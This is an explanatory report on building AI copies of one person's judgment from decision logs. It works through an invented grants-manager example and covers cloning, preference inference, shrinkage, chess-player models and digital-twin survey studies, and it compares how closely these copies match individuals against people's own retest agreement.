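# Learning one person's judgment from decision logs, and the limits of imitating that person

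## What is being learned when a system learns from one person's decisions?

Learning from one person's decisions means training a computer system on a record of those decisions so that it decides later cases as that person would. The record might hold an editor's acceptances and rejections, or a loan officer's approvals. Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

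The *principal* is the person whose judgment the system should follow and on whose behalf it acts. A *decision log* is a record of cases, the information stored about each one, and what the principal decided. A *copy* is a model trained to make the decisions that this particular person would make. Companies and journalists tend to speak loosely of a "digital twin", a "double" or a "clone". *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on the ethics of such systems, defines a digital twin more strictly as a computational representation of a specific person's cognition that is updated with data about that person, and that predicts or simulates the person's thinking or acts as a proxy in conversation or decisions. Developers who have too little data on one worker sometimes substitute a model of similar workers. The paper counts this as a weaker case, and the difference matters when someone uses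 the model as if it revealed that one worker's thinking. The paper also distinguishes a representation of a person from the person, which is easy to forget when a copy answers in the person's voice.

### Why people build copies

The reason for imitating one person's judgment is mostly that the person doesn't have time for all the work that needs it. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating individuals, suggests that an agent trained on someone's messages and past decisions could draft emails, attend routine meetings and prepare briefings for negotiations. It also mentions preserving what a person knows. Some executives have already done part of this.

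Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin issuer Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he first used it to help with drafts. He liked the results enough to open it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now discuss a matter with the double before bringing it to him. Meta was still training a double of Mark Zuckerberg in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026). The company was training an animated character on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on strategy so that it could talk with employees and give them feedback. A separate "CEO agent" was to help Zuckerberg himself, for example by finding information quickly.

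Uber employees built an AI version of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO* reports his remark on a podcast that some teams rehearse their presentations on a "Dara AI" before giving them to him. Slashdot's *Uber Employees Have Built an AI Clone of Their CEO*, from February 2026, adds that the teams use it to adjust their slides and sharpen their delivery. This is closer to a copy in the strict sense than the other two, since its value lies in predicting how one man will react, though Khosrowshahi still hears the presentations himself.

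None of the three doubles makes decisions, as far as these accounts show. They talk, draft and give feedback. The makers of at least Allaire's and Zuckerberg's doubles mainly used what each man had said and written, rather than a list of cases with his yes or no on each. Dotson (2026), in *HelloTwin launches 'Digital Authority' to bring governed AI agents to the enterprise*, reports the vendor's claim that businesses can trust its "twin" with critical decisions. But that twin models a business function such as finance or marketing, using the company's own definitions and metrics, rather than an individual's judgment.

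The double's comments can have the same effect as a decision. If an employee drops a proposal because the double responded unfavorably, the proposal has been refused, and the principal may never learn that it existed.

### An invented example: the grants manager

The following example is an invention, and later sections do their sums on it. A charity makes small grants to local groups. One manager has decided every request for four years, from 2022 to 2025, and the log holds 1,000 of them: 600 approved and 400 refused. For each request the log stores the amount, the purpose, the applicant's record with the charity and the date. Four entries look like this:

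| Request | Date | Amount | Purpose | Applicant's record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 217 | 14 November 2022 | £3,000 | Minibus repairs | Four earlier grants, all reports on time | Approved |
| 421 | 6 September 2023 | £12,000 | Youth theater tour | Two earlier grants, one report late | Refused |
| 743 | 20 December 2024 | £9,000 | Walk-in freezer for a food bank | No earlier grants | Refused |
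| 798 | 11 March 2025 | £7,500 | Kitchen for a lunch club | No earlier grants | Approved |

The manager is the principal. The charity wants a system that handles requests as she does, either because she is retiring or because requests have doubled and she can't handle them all herself.

A system can learn from her log in two broad ways. The first, *behavioral cloning*, uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the decision from the recorded case. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes this as learning a direct mapping from inputs to actions. Here the inputs are the four stored facts, and the action is to approve or refuse. The model doesn't need an account of what the manager was trying to achieve. If she tends to approve small requests from groups that report on time, the model learns that pattern and applies it to the next request.

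*Preference inference* infers what a person wants from what they chose, usually so that a system can pursue the same end by other means. Its best-known form in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning. As Jarrett and colleagues explain it, the method looks for a reward function (a numerical score for how good things are) under which the observed behavior is close to the best available. A second step then trains a system to maximize that score. Applied to the log, the method might infer that the manager strongly wants money accounted for. A system with that goal could propose paying the youth theater in four installments, each on receipt of a report. No request in the log was ever settled that way, and a cloned model could only approve or refuse.

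The greater freedom has a drawback, because most of these methods, as Jarrett and colleagues point out, assume that the person they observe is an ideal or nearly ideal decision-maker. It is hard to say whether a method can drop that assumption and still distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes they make, and a separate literature addresses this question.

### Four things a system could be aiming at

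"Decide as the manager would" sounds like one instruction. It covers at least four, and request 743 pulls them apart.

*What the principal did.* The log records that the manager refused the request for the freezer, and a system that only had to reproduce the log could look that up. She decided on the last Friday before Christmas, with 40 requests on her desk and the year's budget nearly spent, but the log includes none of these circumstances.

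The system could be learning *what the principal would do in a new case*. In April 2026 another food bank, also with no earlier grants, asks for £9,000 for the same freezer. The budget is fresh and the week is quiet, so the manager would approve it. A correct prediction must therefore differ from the decision in the most similar log entry, and the only stored clue to the reason is the date.

*What the principal wants.* She wants fresh food to reach families who would otherwise go without. Suppose a wholesaler two streets away has empty cold storage and would lend it. A system working toward her goal would put the food bank in touch with the wholesaler and keep the £9,000 for something else, rather than approve or refuse the request.

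A system could learn the principal's *considered judgment*, which is what she would decide with enough time, attention and relevant information. Suppose the wholesaler is not an option. Given a free afternoon, she would read the food bank's lease, notice that it runs out in the autumn, and approve the freezer on condition that the landlord renews. This is still her decision, made in her official role and under its rules, such as the duty to treat applicants even-handedly. A system that pursued her wants directly might not follow those rules unless someone had included them in its goal.

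So the same freezer can lead to a refusal, an approval, a call to a wholesaler or a conditional grant, and each is arguably what the manager "would" do.

The philosophical literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want or should want, draws related distinctions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) concentrates on one person and one agent and asks what the agent should follow. It could follow the person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the person's revealed preferences (those shown by behavior), or the person's informed preferences (what the person would want the agent to do if rational and informed). A log of approvals contains no request addressed to the system, so a system that has only the log cannot follow instructions or the intentions behind them. Inferring what the manager wants directly from the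 manager's decisions gives revealed preferences. Informed preferences are close to considered judgment.

Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences apply to the grants office with little change. People choose badly because they lack information, and they adapt to their circumstances and ask for less than they would otherwise want. Their behavior also shows only how they handle choices they have actually faced, so it is little guide to emergencies, which may matter most. The manager, for example, has never had to decide on a request made the morning after a flood. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and gives the example of a person who clicks on a link that does them no good.

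Informed preferences avoid many of these errors, but nobody can observe them. Gabriel notes that observed preferences therefore need a corrective filter, and that applying one makes the method no longer strictly empirical. Someone must decide what counts as a mistake. The person may have refused request 743 because the Christmas rush distorted their judgment, or because the budget was empty, which would be a good reason. The log contains the date and the word "refused", which fit both explanations.

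The choice of method often settles the choice of target before anyone has discussed it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) links ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases to something like informed preferences. By the same reasoning, behavioral cloning targets what the principal would actually do, including when hasty. That is the right target for Uber's rehearsals, because a team preparing for Khosrowshahi wants to know how he will react on the day, including any impatience, and a wiser version of him would be worse practice. Reproducing the principal's mood on a given day is much harder to defend in a system that approves grants.

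Some authors think even a corrected preference may be the wrong thing to aim at. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of these but a poor final goal. On this view, the manager's refusals are clues to what she thinks a charity owes its applicants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences exist at several layers, with no agreed way to say which layer has authority, and that they change, partly through contact with the system that is learning them. A manager who reads a copy's recommendations every morning may come to share them, and the copy would then have partly shaped her later decisions. A log is still useful, but what she wants is less settled than what she did, and anyone who claims to have learned it should specify which layer of preference they mean and when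 she held it.

### Agreeing with the principal and being right

None of the four targets guarantees a good decision. Suppose the manager takes her free afternoon, the landlord renews the lease, and she approves the freezer. That summer, the food bank closes after its only coordinator moves away. The grant was wasted even though her judgment was careful, and a perfect copy of her considered judgment would have made the same decision.

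*Agreement* is how often a copy's decisions match the principal's. *Validity* is how well judgments correlate with the true outcome. The two can differ widely. If an auditor with perfect hindsight checked 1,000 of the manager's decisions and found 800 of them right, a copy that reproduced every decision would also be right 800 times. A copy that matched her on only 900 would be right 900 times if all 100 differences fell on her mistakes, but 700 times if they all fell on decisions she got right. Agreement is 90 percent in both cases, so the charity cannot use it alone to determine which copy it has bought.

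*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out professional work, treats the quality of the work and fidelity to the person as separate things to verify. Which matters more depends on the decision. If a copy picks paintings for the principal's own living room, the principal's taste is almost the only standard, so fidelity is nearly all that matters. A grant decision also affects the applicants and the families behind them, so the manager's approval is not a sufficient standard. Gabriel makes the general point that a study of what people do cannot by itself establish what they ought to do, since they could be mistaken.

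There are two reasons for caution. First, a log records what the principal did with the information and time she had, so a system can at best infer her wants and considered judgment from it. Second, all 1,000 entries come from one fallible person, with no second opinion on any of them, so a mistake she makes regularly looks the same in the log as her good sense.

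## How is one person's decision rule fitted to a log?

A developer fits a person's decision rule by choosing a family of possible rules and searching it for the one that best predicts the recorded decisions. The family may be an equation with four adjustable numbers or a neural network with billions. The search nearly always uses the same score to compare rules, whichever family is chosen.

### The cloning loss

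In behavioral cloning, the model returns a probability for each possible decision on a recorded case. Training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(decision | case)

The sum runs over all entries in the log, and p(decision | case) is the probability the model gave to the principal's actual decision. The grants manager approved request 798, the kitchen for a lunch club. If the model had given approval a probability of 0.9, this entry would add 0.11 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 it would add 0.69, and at 0.05 it would add 3.00, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

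A model that ignored the requests and always gave approval a probability of 0.6, the manager's overall rate, would have a loss of 673 on her 1,000 decisions. To get a lower loss, a model has to find a relation between the facts of a request and her answer. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) minimize the same loss, averaged over decisions, for chess, where the cases are board positions and the decisions are a player's moves.

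After minimizing the loss, the developer still has to choose how to turn the model's probabilities into decisions. Suppose the person approves 70 percent of requests of a certain kind, for reasons the log doesn't show, and the model correctly gives each one a 0.7 probability of approval. If the model always picks the likelier decision, it will approve all of these requests and agree with the person 70 percent of the time. Approving each request at random with probability 0.7 would instead match the person's approval rate, but agreement would fall to 58 percent.

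### Policy capturing

Psychologists have a simpler method, *policy capturing*, which they have often used to ask whether a fitted rule can beat the judge. The researcher lists the cues, meaning the recorded facts that might matter, collects the judge's ratings of many cases, and fits a linear regression of the ratings on the cues. This gives a weight for each cue. Suppose the manager had also scored every request from 0 to 100, and the regression came out as

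score = 60 − 3 × (amount in thousands of pounds) + 5 × (reports on time) − 10 × (late reports)

The minibus repairs would score 71, the youth theater tour 19, the food bank's freezer 33 and the lunch club's kitchen 37.5. With a cut-off at 35, the rule reproduces all four decisions. If the log contains only approvals and refusals, researchers can use logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability and can minimize the cloning loss directly.

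The charity can read such a rule, which is its great advantage over a neural network, but can easily read too much into it. Here the freezer and the kitchen differ only by £1,500, so price explains the refusal under the rule, though the Christmas rush or the empty budget may have mattered more. A cue can also predict a decision without being anyone's reason for it. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) fits separate models for individual US justices. Features that count questions at the hearing carry 42 percent of the weight in the models for Rehnquist and 5 percent in those for Souter, though presumably neither justice based his decisions on the number of questions.

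The weights can still be stable for a given judge. *JudgeProfile* (2026) applies logistic regression to the verdicts of language models that compare pairs of answers. When the researchers split one judge's verdicts in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of weights agreed closely (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). The average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.61. People are likely to be less consistent than these models.

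A regression with many cues and few cases will also fit chance patterns in those cases. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a regression that used 34 text properties to predict who had written each of 300 messages. Its predictions correlated with the truth at 0.56 on the messages used for fitting and 0.40 on held-out messages. A policy-capturing study that reports only the correlation on the cases used for fitting overstates how much of the policy it has captured.

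### Fine-tuning on one person

Four weights can't describe how someone plays chess, so the Maia project used neural networks to predict human moves rather than good ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes nine networks, each trained on 12 million games by players at a different level of strength. Each network models a population, predicting what a typical player at that level would do.

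McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, then built models of individual players by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a finished model on new data. For each of 400 people, they started from the population model for the strongest players and trained it further on that person's games, adjusting every layer of the network. Accuracy here is how often the model's first choice was the move the person made.

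| Games by the player | Nearest population model | Individual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personalization made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the network fitted chance patterns because the sample was too small. With 5,000 or more games, personalization improved the predictions, and the individual models differed enough that they could be used to identify, with 98 percent accuracy, which of 400 candidates had played a set of 100 games.

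Few people leave that much evidence. Tang and colleagues estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1 percent of players on Lichess, the site that supplied the data, have played that many. They count about 40 usable decisions per game, so the manager's four years of work contain only as many decisions as 25 games. Approving or refusing is a simpler choice than picking a chess move, so a copy of her should need fewer examples, but her log has 200 times fewer decisions than 5,000 games provide.

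### Borrowing from other people

The usual method is to start with a model of many people and adjust it toward the one person as far as the evidence justifies. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls the estimate for an individual toward the group average.

Suppose the charity wants to know how generously the manager scores first-time applicants. Her scores for similar requests vary around her own long-run average with variance σ², the variance within a person. The long-run averages of different grants officers vary around a common mean with variance τ², the variance between people. After n decisions there are two sources of information about her: her own average so far, which has an error variance of σ²/n, and the officers' common mean, from which she probably differs by an amount with variance τ². Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives

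estimate = w × (her average) + (1 − w) × (the common mean), where w = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

If σ²/τ² = 30, the weight on her own record is w = 20/50 = 0.40 after 20 decisions and w = 200/230 = 0.87 after 200. If other officers average 50 points and she has averaged 40, the estimate for her is 46 after 20 decisions and 41.3 after 200. The ratio would be higher, and the group would get more weight, if she were more erratic or if members of her profession thought more alike.

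So after 20 decisions, 60 percent of the weight in the copy of the manager comes from other people's decisions. A larger log doesn't necessarily lower that share, because n counts only decisions that bear on the question at hand. A log of 1,000 entries may contain only 20 requests above £10,000 from first-time applicants, and none made the morning after a flood. For a request made that morning, w is zero and the copy's answer comes entirely from the group.

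The choice of group therefore matters. Officers at large foundations may be stricter with new applicants than officers at small charities, and a copy built on their decisions will share that strictness wherever the manager's log has few relevant cases. Shrinkage reduces average error across many people, but it makes the copy of an unusual person too conventional. If the charity wants a copy of the manager because she takes chances on unknown applicants, shrinkage will weaken that trait, and no one can tell from a single recommendation how much of it reflects her judgment rather than the group's.

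Developers of neural networks face the same trade-off when they decide how much of the network one person's data may change, although the network doesn't compute w. Tang and colleagues first trained a model on well-documented players at every level of strength, representing each player by a vector, a short list of numbers. For a new player, a second network found the most similar of these players and blended their vectors into a starting point. Training then adjusted only the new player's vector. With 20 games, this method reached 53.2 percent accuracy, compared with 51.5 percent for the ordinary population model and 51.9 percent for fine-tuning a vector without the first stage.

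About half of the improvement over a start based on rating alone came from finding similar players, before any training on the new player's moves. Tang and colleagues also tried training the whole network on the new player's games. With 20 games, this did slightly worse than training only the vector (53.0 against 53.2 percent), and with 500 it did slightly better (54.0 against 53.7), roughly as one would expect from the formula.

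Two papers use variations on the shared model. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) combines a common set of skills with a "style vector" for each player in chess and the video game Rocket League. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a single network with a separate output for each person who labels texts.

A model fitted to one person's decisions may not be recognizable as that person. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted one vector for each of 16 chess champions and raised average accuracy from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, fine-tuned a full network on each of 14 top players and concluded that the attempts "mostly failed". Hikaru Nakamura's model gained 3.2 points over the starting model, but seven models gained less than one point and Bobby Fischer's lost half a point.

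Badanin attributes the small gains to a shortage of games, but Alireza Firouzja gained only 0.4 points even though he had the most data. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had also found it hard to personalize models to grandmasters, and suggested that the strongest players mostly choose near-optimal moves. If so, their moves show less individuality. Badanin also chose the training recipe using Nakamura's games, which may have favored Nakamura.

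### Past judgments in the prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put the principal's earlier decisions into the prompt, the text a language model processes before it answers. For the manager's copy, the prompt would contain a few of her past requests with her decisions, then a new request. Where those examples give no guidance, the copy falls back on what the language model would have decided without them, which reflects a group of people that nobody chose.

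In *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024) compared giving a model examples of a person's decisions with fine-tuning it. They had data on 297 people who each sorted 60 emails into phishing and legitimate. They gave GPT-3.5 the person's decisions on the most similar earlier emails. They first fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 on such histories, and it imitated individuals better. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's prior knowledge did not always help, which makes sense when the aim is to reproduce one person's mistakes.

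He, Qi and colleagues (2026) study prompting more thoroughly in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could answer "neutral". The software logged what each annotator opened and for how long. Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud.

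For each annotator and task, He and colleagues set aside 60 judgments for testing and drew one to eight examples from the other 40. The language model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, then predicted which reply they would prefer. The examples contained the judgments alone or with the interface data, the spoken reasons, or both.

Adding reasons improved accuracy, while adding interface data mostly reduced it. He and colleagues recommend giving the model eight examples with reasons. Compared with giving the same model no examples, this raised accuracy from 48.2 to 58.1 percent on harmlessness and from 50.0 to 55.8 percent on helpfulness. Part of the gain came from using the annotator's own examples, which, averaged over configurations, beat another annotator's by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness.

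PersonaJudge was not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's own most frequent answer (1.9 points worse on harmlessness, 4.2 better on helpfulness). He and colleagues emphasize the cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, because a model that always predicted the majority answer would get all of these wrong. PersonaJudge got 36 to 37 percent of them right, compared with 33 percent for a random guess among three answers. Annotators who often disagreed with the majority were also harder to predict, as expected if the model defaults to conventional judgments. The four language models were all more than a year old when the paper appeared, so newer ones may do better.

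### Predicting one kind of decision from another

If the manager has made few grant decisions, her decisions about hiring or purchasing might help. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in the laboratory in *Cross-Centaur*. About 600 people each did up to six tasks from two of four categories: learning which option pays best, trading off risk or delay against reward, inferring patterns, and dividing money or cooperating with others. The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model. It read a description of one task, everything the person had done in it, and a description of a second task, then predicted the person's choices in the second task. Training used the cloning loss, computed only on the choices.

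The model predicted people outside its training data better than a version trained only on an earlier collection of experiments, which doesn't track individuals across tasks. When predicting tradeoff tasks from a task in another category, the model had a loss of 0.720, compared with 0.802 for the other version. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the better model was also trained on other people's data from the target tasks.

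Asano and colleagues ran a better control by replacing the person's history with a stranger's. For tradeoff tasks, the loss was 0.790 with the right person's history, 0.858 with a stranger's and 0.889 with none. The model therefore put about 7 percent more probability on the actual choice with the right person's history than with a stranger's. For pattern tasks, the losses were 0.780, 0.786 and 0.804, so the right person's history added less than 1 percent over a stranger's. The gains were also smaller on tasks the model had not been trained on. In one of the learning tasks, the model's simulated people differed from each other less than real people did, which is consistent with shrinkage toward the average.

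### A fair test

The copy will be used on requests that arrive after its training, so it should be tested on later decisions too. If the charity drew its test cases at random from all four years, some would come from the same week as training cases, or from the same applicant reapplying, and the copy would look better than it is. The log has roughly 750 requests through the end of 2024 and about 250 from 2025. The charity could fit the copy on the earlier requests, use the first half of 2025 to settle choices such as which cues to include, and test it only once, on the second half.

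The chess studies do something similar. Badanin held out each player's newest games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues held out both the last month of play and a random sample, and got similar results on the two. This similarity is reassuring for chess, where the rules stay fixed, but less so for a charity whose budget and applicants change.

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. Suppose the copy agrees with the manager on 83 percent of the later requests. Approving every request might agree with her 60 percent of the time. A model of the average grants officer, fitted to other people's decisions on similar requests, might reach 80 percent, because most officers would refuse the same hopeless applications. Only the last three percentage points would then be evidence that the copy has learned anything about her in particular. If the charity has no data on other officers, it can use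 a language model's decisions without any of her examples as the baseline, as He and colleagues did, though that baseline doesn't represent any particular person or group.

A model of another person is also a useful control. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, built models of eight elite players without using any games they had played against each other, then had the models play those matches. With one of the methods, the correct assignment of models to players reproduced the real choice of openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments.

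The measure of fit should depend on what the copy is for. Sogliuzzo and colleagues added a search procedure that cut accuracy from 45.5 to 26.3 percent but brought the overall distribution of moves closer to each champion's. They warn that smoothing may explain part of the closer match. For a sparring partner, the right general style might be good enough. For grants, the charity should count agreement case by case, because refusing the right number of people overall does not help an applicant whom the copy wrongly refuses. It should not expect 100 percent agreement, since the manager herself would not always decide the same case the same way.

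Even with 250 later decisions, an agreement rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way. With 125, the margin is about seven points. Comparing the copy and the average-officer model on the same requests narrows the uncertainty somewhat, but a three-point advantage could still easily be luck.

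## How closely do current models match one particular person?

No model can match a person perfectly, because people don't always repeat their own decisions. Researchers therefore report a model's accuracy alongside the person's *retest agreement*, which is how often the person gives the same answer when the same case comes up again. Many divide the model's accuracy by the retest agreement and call the result normalized accuracy. The best possible model can score above 100 percent on this scale, so 100 percent is not a perfect score.

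### The limit set by retest agreement

Suppose the manager approves a certain kind of request with probability q = 0.9 and refuses it otherwise, for reasons that vary from day to day. If she decides the same request twice, independently, she approves it both times with probability q² and refuses it both times with probability (1 − q)². So

retest agreement = q² + (1 − q)² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

A model that always approves such requests matches her decisions 90 percent of the time. No model can do better, since her occasional refusals are random. When she judges the same request twice, she agrees with herself only 82 percent of the time, because either decision could be a random refusal. The model's normalized accuracy is therefore 0.90/0.82, or 110 percent.

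Retest agreement alone doesn't determine the highest accuracy a model can reach. The manager would also repeat herself 82 percent of the time if she were certain about 64 percent of requests and tossed a coin for the other 36 percent. The best possible model would then match all of the certain decisions and half of the coin tosses, for an accuracy of 64 + 18 = 82 percent. For yes-or-no decisions, a retest agreement of 82 percent therefore puts the highest possible accuracy between 82 and 90 percent, depending on how many requests she is unsure about and how unsure she is.

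Scores on a scale have a similar limit. Treat each score as a stable part T plus random noise E. The *reliability*, r, is the correlation between two sets of scores that the person gives to the same cases, and it equals Var(T)/Var(T + E). A perfect model would predict T exactly, and its correlation with the person's actual scores would be

Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(T + E)) = √r

With a reliability (r) of 0.61, the limit on the correlation is 0.78. Some studies report the squared correlation, the share of variance the model explains. The limit for that measure is r, or 61 percent. The person's own earlier score explains only r², or 37 percent, because it contains noise too.

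All of this assumes the person's views stay the same between the two tests. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that real changes of opinion lower the retest figure, which makes people seem less reliable than they are. The figure rises when people remember their first answers.

### Three studies of digital twins

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, because researchers can easily ask someone the same question twice. In these studies, a person's "digital twin" is usually a language model that is given a long record about that person before it answers new questions.

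Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did everything except the interview again. The first version of the paper reported that twins built from the interviews reached 85 percent of retest accuracy on the General Social Survey. A later revision used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added more comparisons:

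| Prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview twins now reach 87 percent of retest accuracy, compared with 75 percent for giving everyone the most common answer and 44 percent for random guessing. Progress is easier to judge against the 20-point gap in raw accuracy between the most common answer and the retest. The interview closes half of that gap, the interview and survey answers together close two thirds, and demographics close almost none.

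*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset built for the same purpose. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three waves, covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on bias. A fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions. The researchers held out the bias experiments and built a digital twin of each participant from the other answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), the twins' accuracy was 71.7 percent, about 88 percent of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers, but the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects.

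Several of the same researchers then gave the twins a harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) brought back 1,784 of the participants across 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to its person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it measures whether a twin scores high when its own person does.

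| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given the 500 answers was just over one point more accurate than a model given no information about the person. The answers improved the correlation more, but at 0.197 it was still weak.

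### Matching the average and matching the individual

A model can have high accuracy but weak correlation because people mostly agree with each other. If 90 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone is right 90 percent of the time but can't distinguish one person from another.

Correlation can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the twins with the full record put the two people in the right order. That would be enough for a researcher who wants to know which people feel less in control, but not for someone who needs a particular person's answer.

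Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how well models predict the ways one person's answers differ from the average. For every question, they subtracted the average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then calculated the squared correlation between the real and predicted deviations. For example, if grant officers on average score a request at 70 and the manager scores it at 50, the model has to predict her deviation of −20.

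The first version of the paper by Ahn and colleagues reported a figure of 3.05 percent, against a human retest benchmark of 53.6 percent, and mentioned more than 400,000 participants. That total covers four datasets, and nearly all of those people come from one collection of 210 studies. The 3.05 percent comes from 1,728 participants in the studies by Peng and colleagues. Those participants answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues took the 53.6 percent from the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500. This benchmark is the reliability r, which is the right limit for a squared correlation if people answer the questions in the Peng studies about as consistently as the repeated ones.

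A revised version estimates the limit at 61.2 percent, using 49 repeated questions, and puts the models at between 1.8 and 10.8 percent, depending on the dataset. The gap is large whether measured by variance explained or by correlation, though it looks smaller by correlation. A model that explains 3.05 percent of the variance when 53.6 percent is possible captures about 6 percent of what a perfect model would. The corresponding correlations are 0.17 and 0.73, so by that measure the model reaches about a quarter of the limit.

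The twins contained some information about the people they were meant to imitate. When the researchers randomly reassigned the twins to other participants 10,000 times, the best result was 0.028 percent, about a hundredth of the result for correctly matched twins.

The high accuracy came from similarities between people's answers, as a simple baseline shows. Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answer by averaging everyone else's answers to the same question, using no information about that person. This baseline beat the language model in all four datasets, by one to three points. On their reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, it reached 92.6 percent of retest accuracy, while the language model's twins reached 89.0 percent.

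The baseline uses real people's answers to the question being predicted, and anyone who had those might not need a twin. That makes the comparison unfair if the aim is to replace a survey. It matters less if the aim is to copy one person, because the baseline uses no information about that person, and a model that does worse than it has captured little that is specific to them. The study by Peng and colleagues includes a fairer comparison, a model given no personal information, and the model given the full record did only slightly better.

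The revised paper also divides the variation in people's deviations into three parts. A general tendency to answer high or low accounts for 6.4 percent, stable reactions to particular questions for 54.8 percent, and noise for the remaining 38.8 percent. The manager's general strictness would belong to the first part, and a lasting dislike of touring theater to the second. The language model recovered about 10 percent of the question-specific part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent, so a general portrait of the person misses most of what is predictable about these reactions.

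### Filling in the person from a stereotype

When the record doesn't show how a person would answer, a language model answers as other people would, often people similar to that person. Peng and colleagues measured this using "twins", which are models given one person's full record. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from the person's own answers, but by only 0.175 from those of a model with no personal information and 0.132 from those of a model given only the person's demographics. The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

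A copy of the grants manager might substitute a stereotype of people who work for small charities for her own judgment and favor youth projects, even though her log shows that she refused the youth theater tour. Its explanation might still sound like her, which would make the substitution harder to notice.

Surveys of simulated groups show similar effects. Smith (2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew Research Center) reports that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. But models don't exaggerate every difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026, *Plausible but Not Valid*) gave 37 language models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and changed one detail at a time. Changing the person's role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing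 education moved them by 0.33, less than the real 0.44, and changing gender hardly moved them.

With richer records, a twin can match its person more closely than it matches a stereotype. In the study by Park and colleagues, twins given only demographics agreed with a generic model 75 percent of the time and with their own person 61 percent of the time. For twins given the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 percent. These twins still overstated how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 among these twins and 0.57 among the demographics-only twins.

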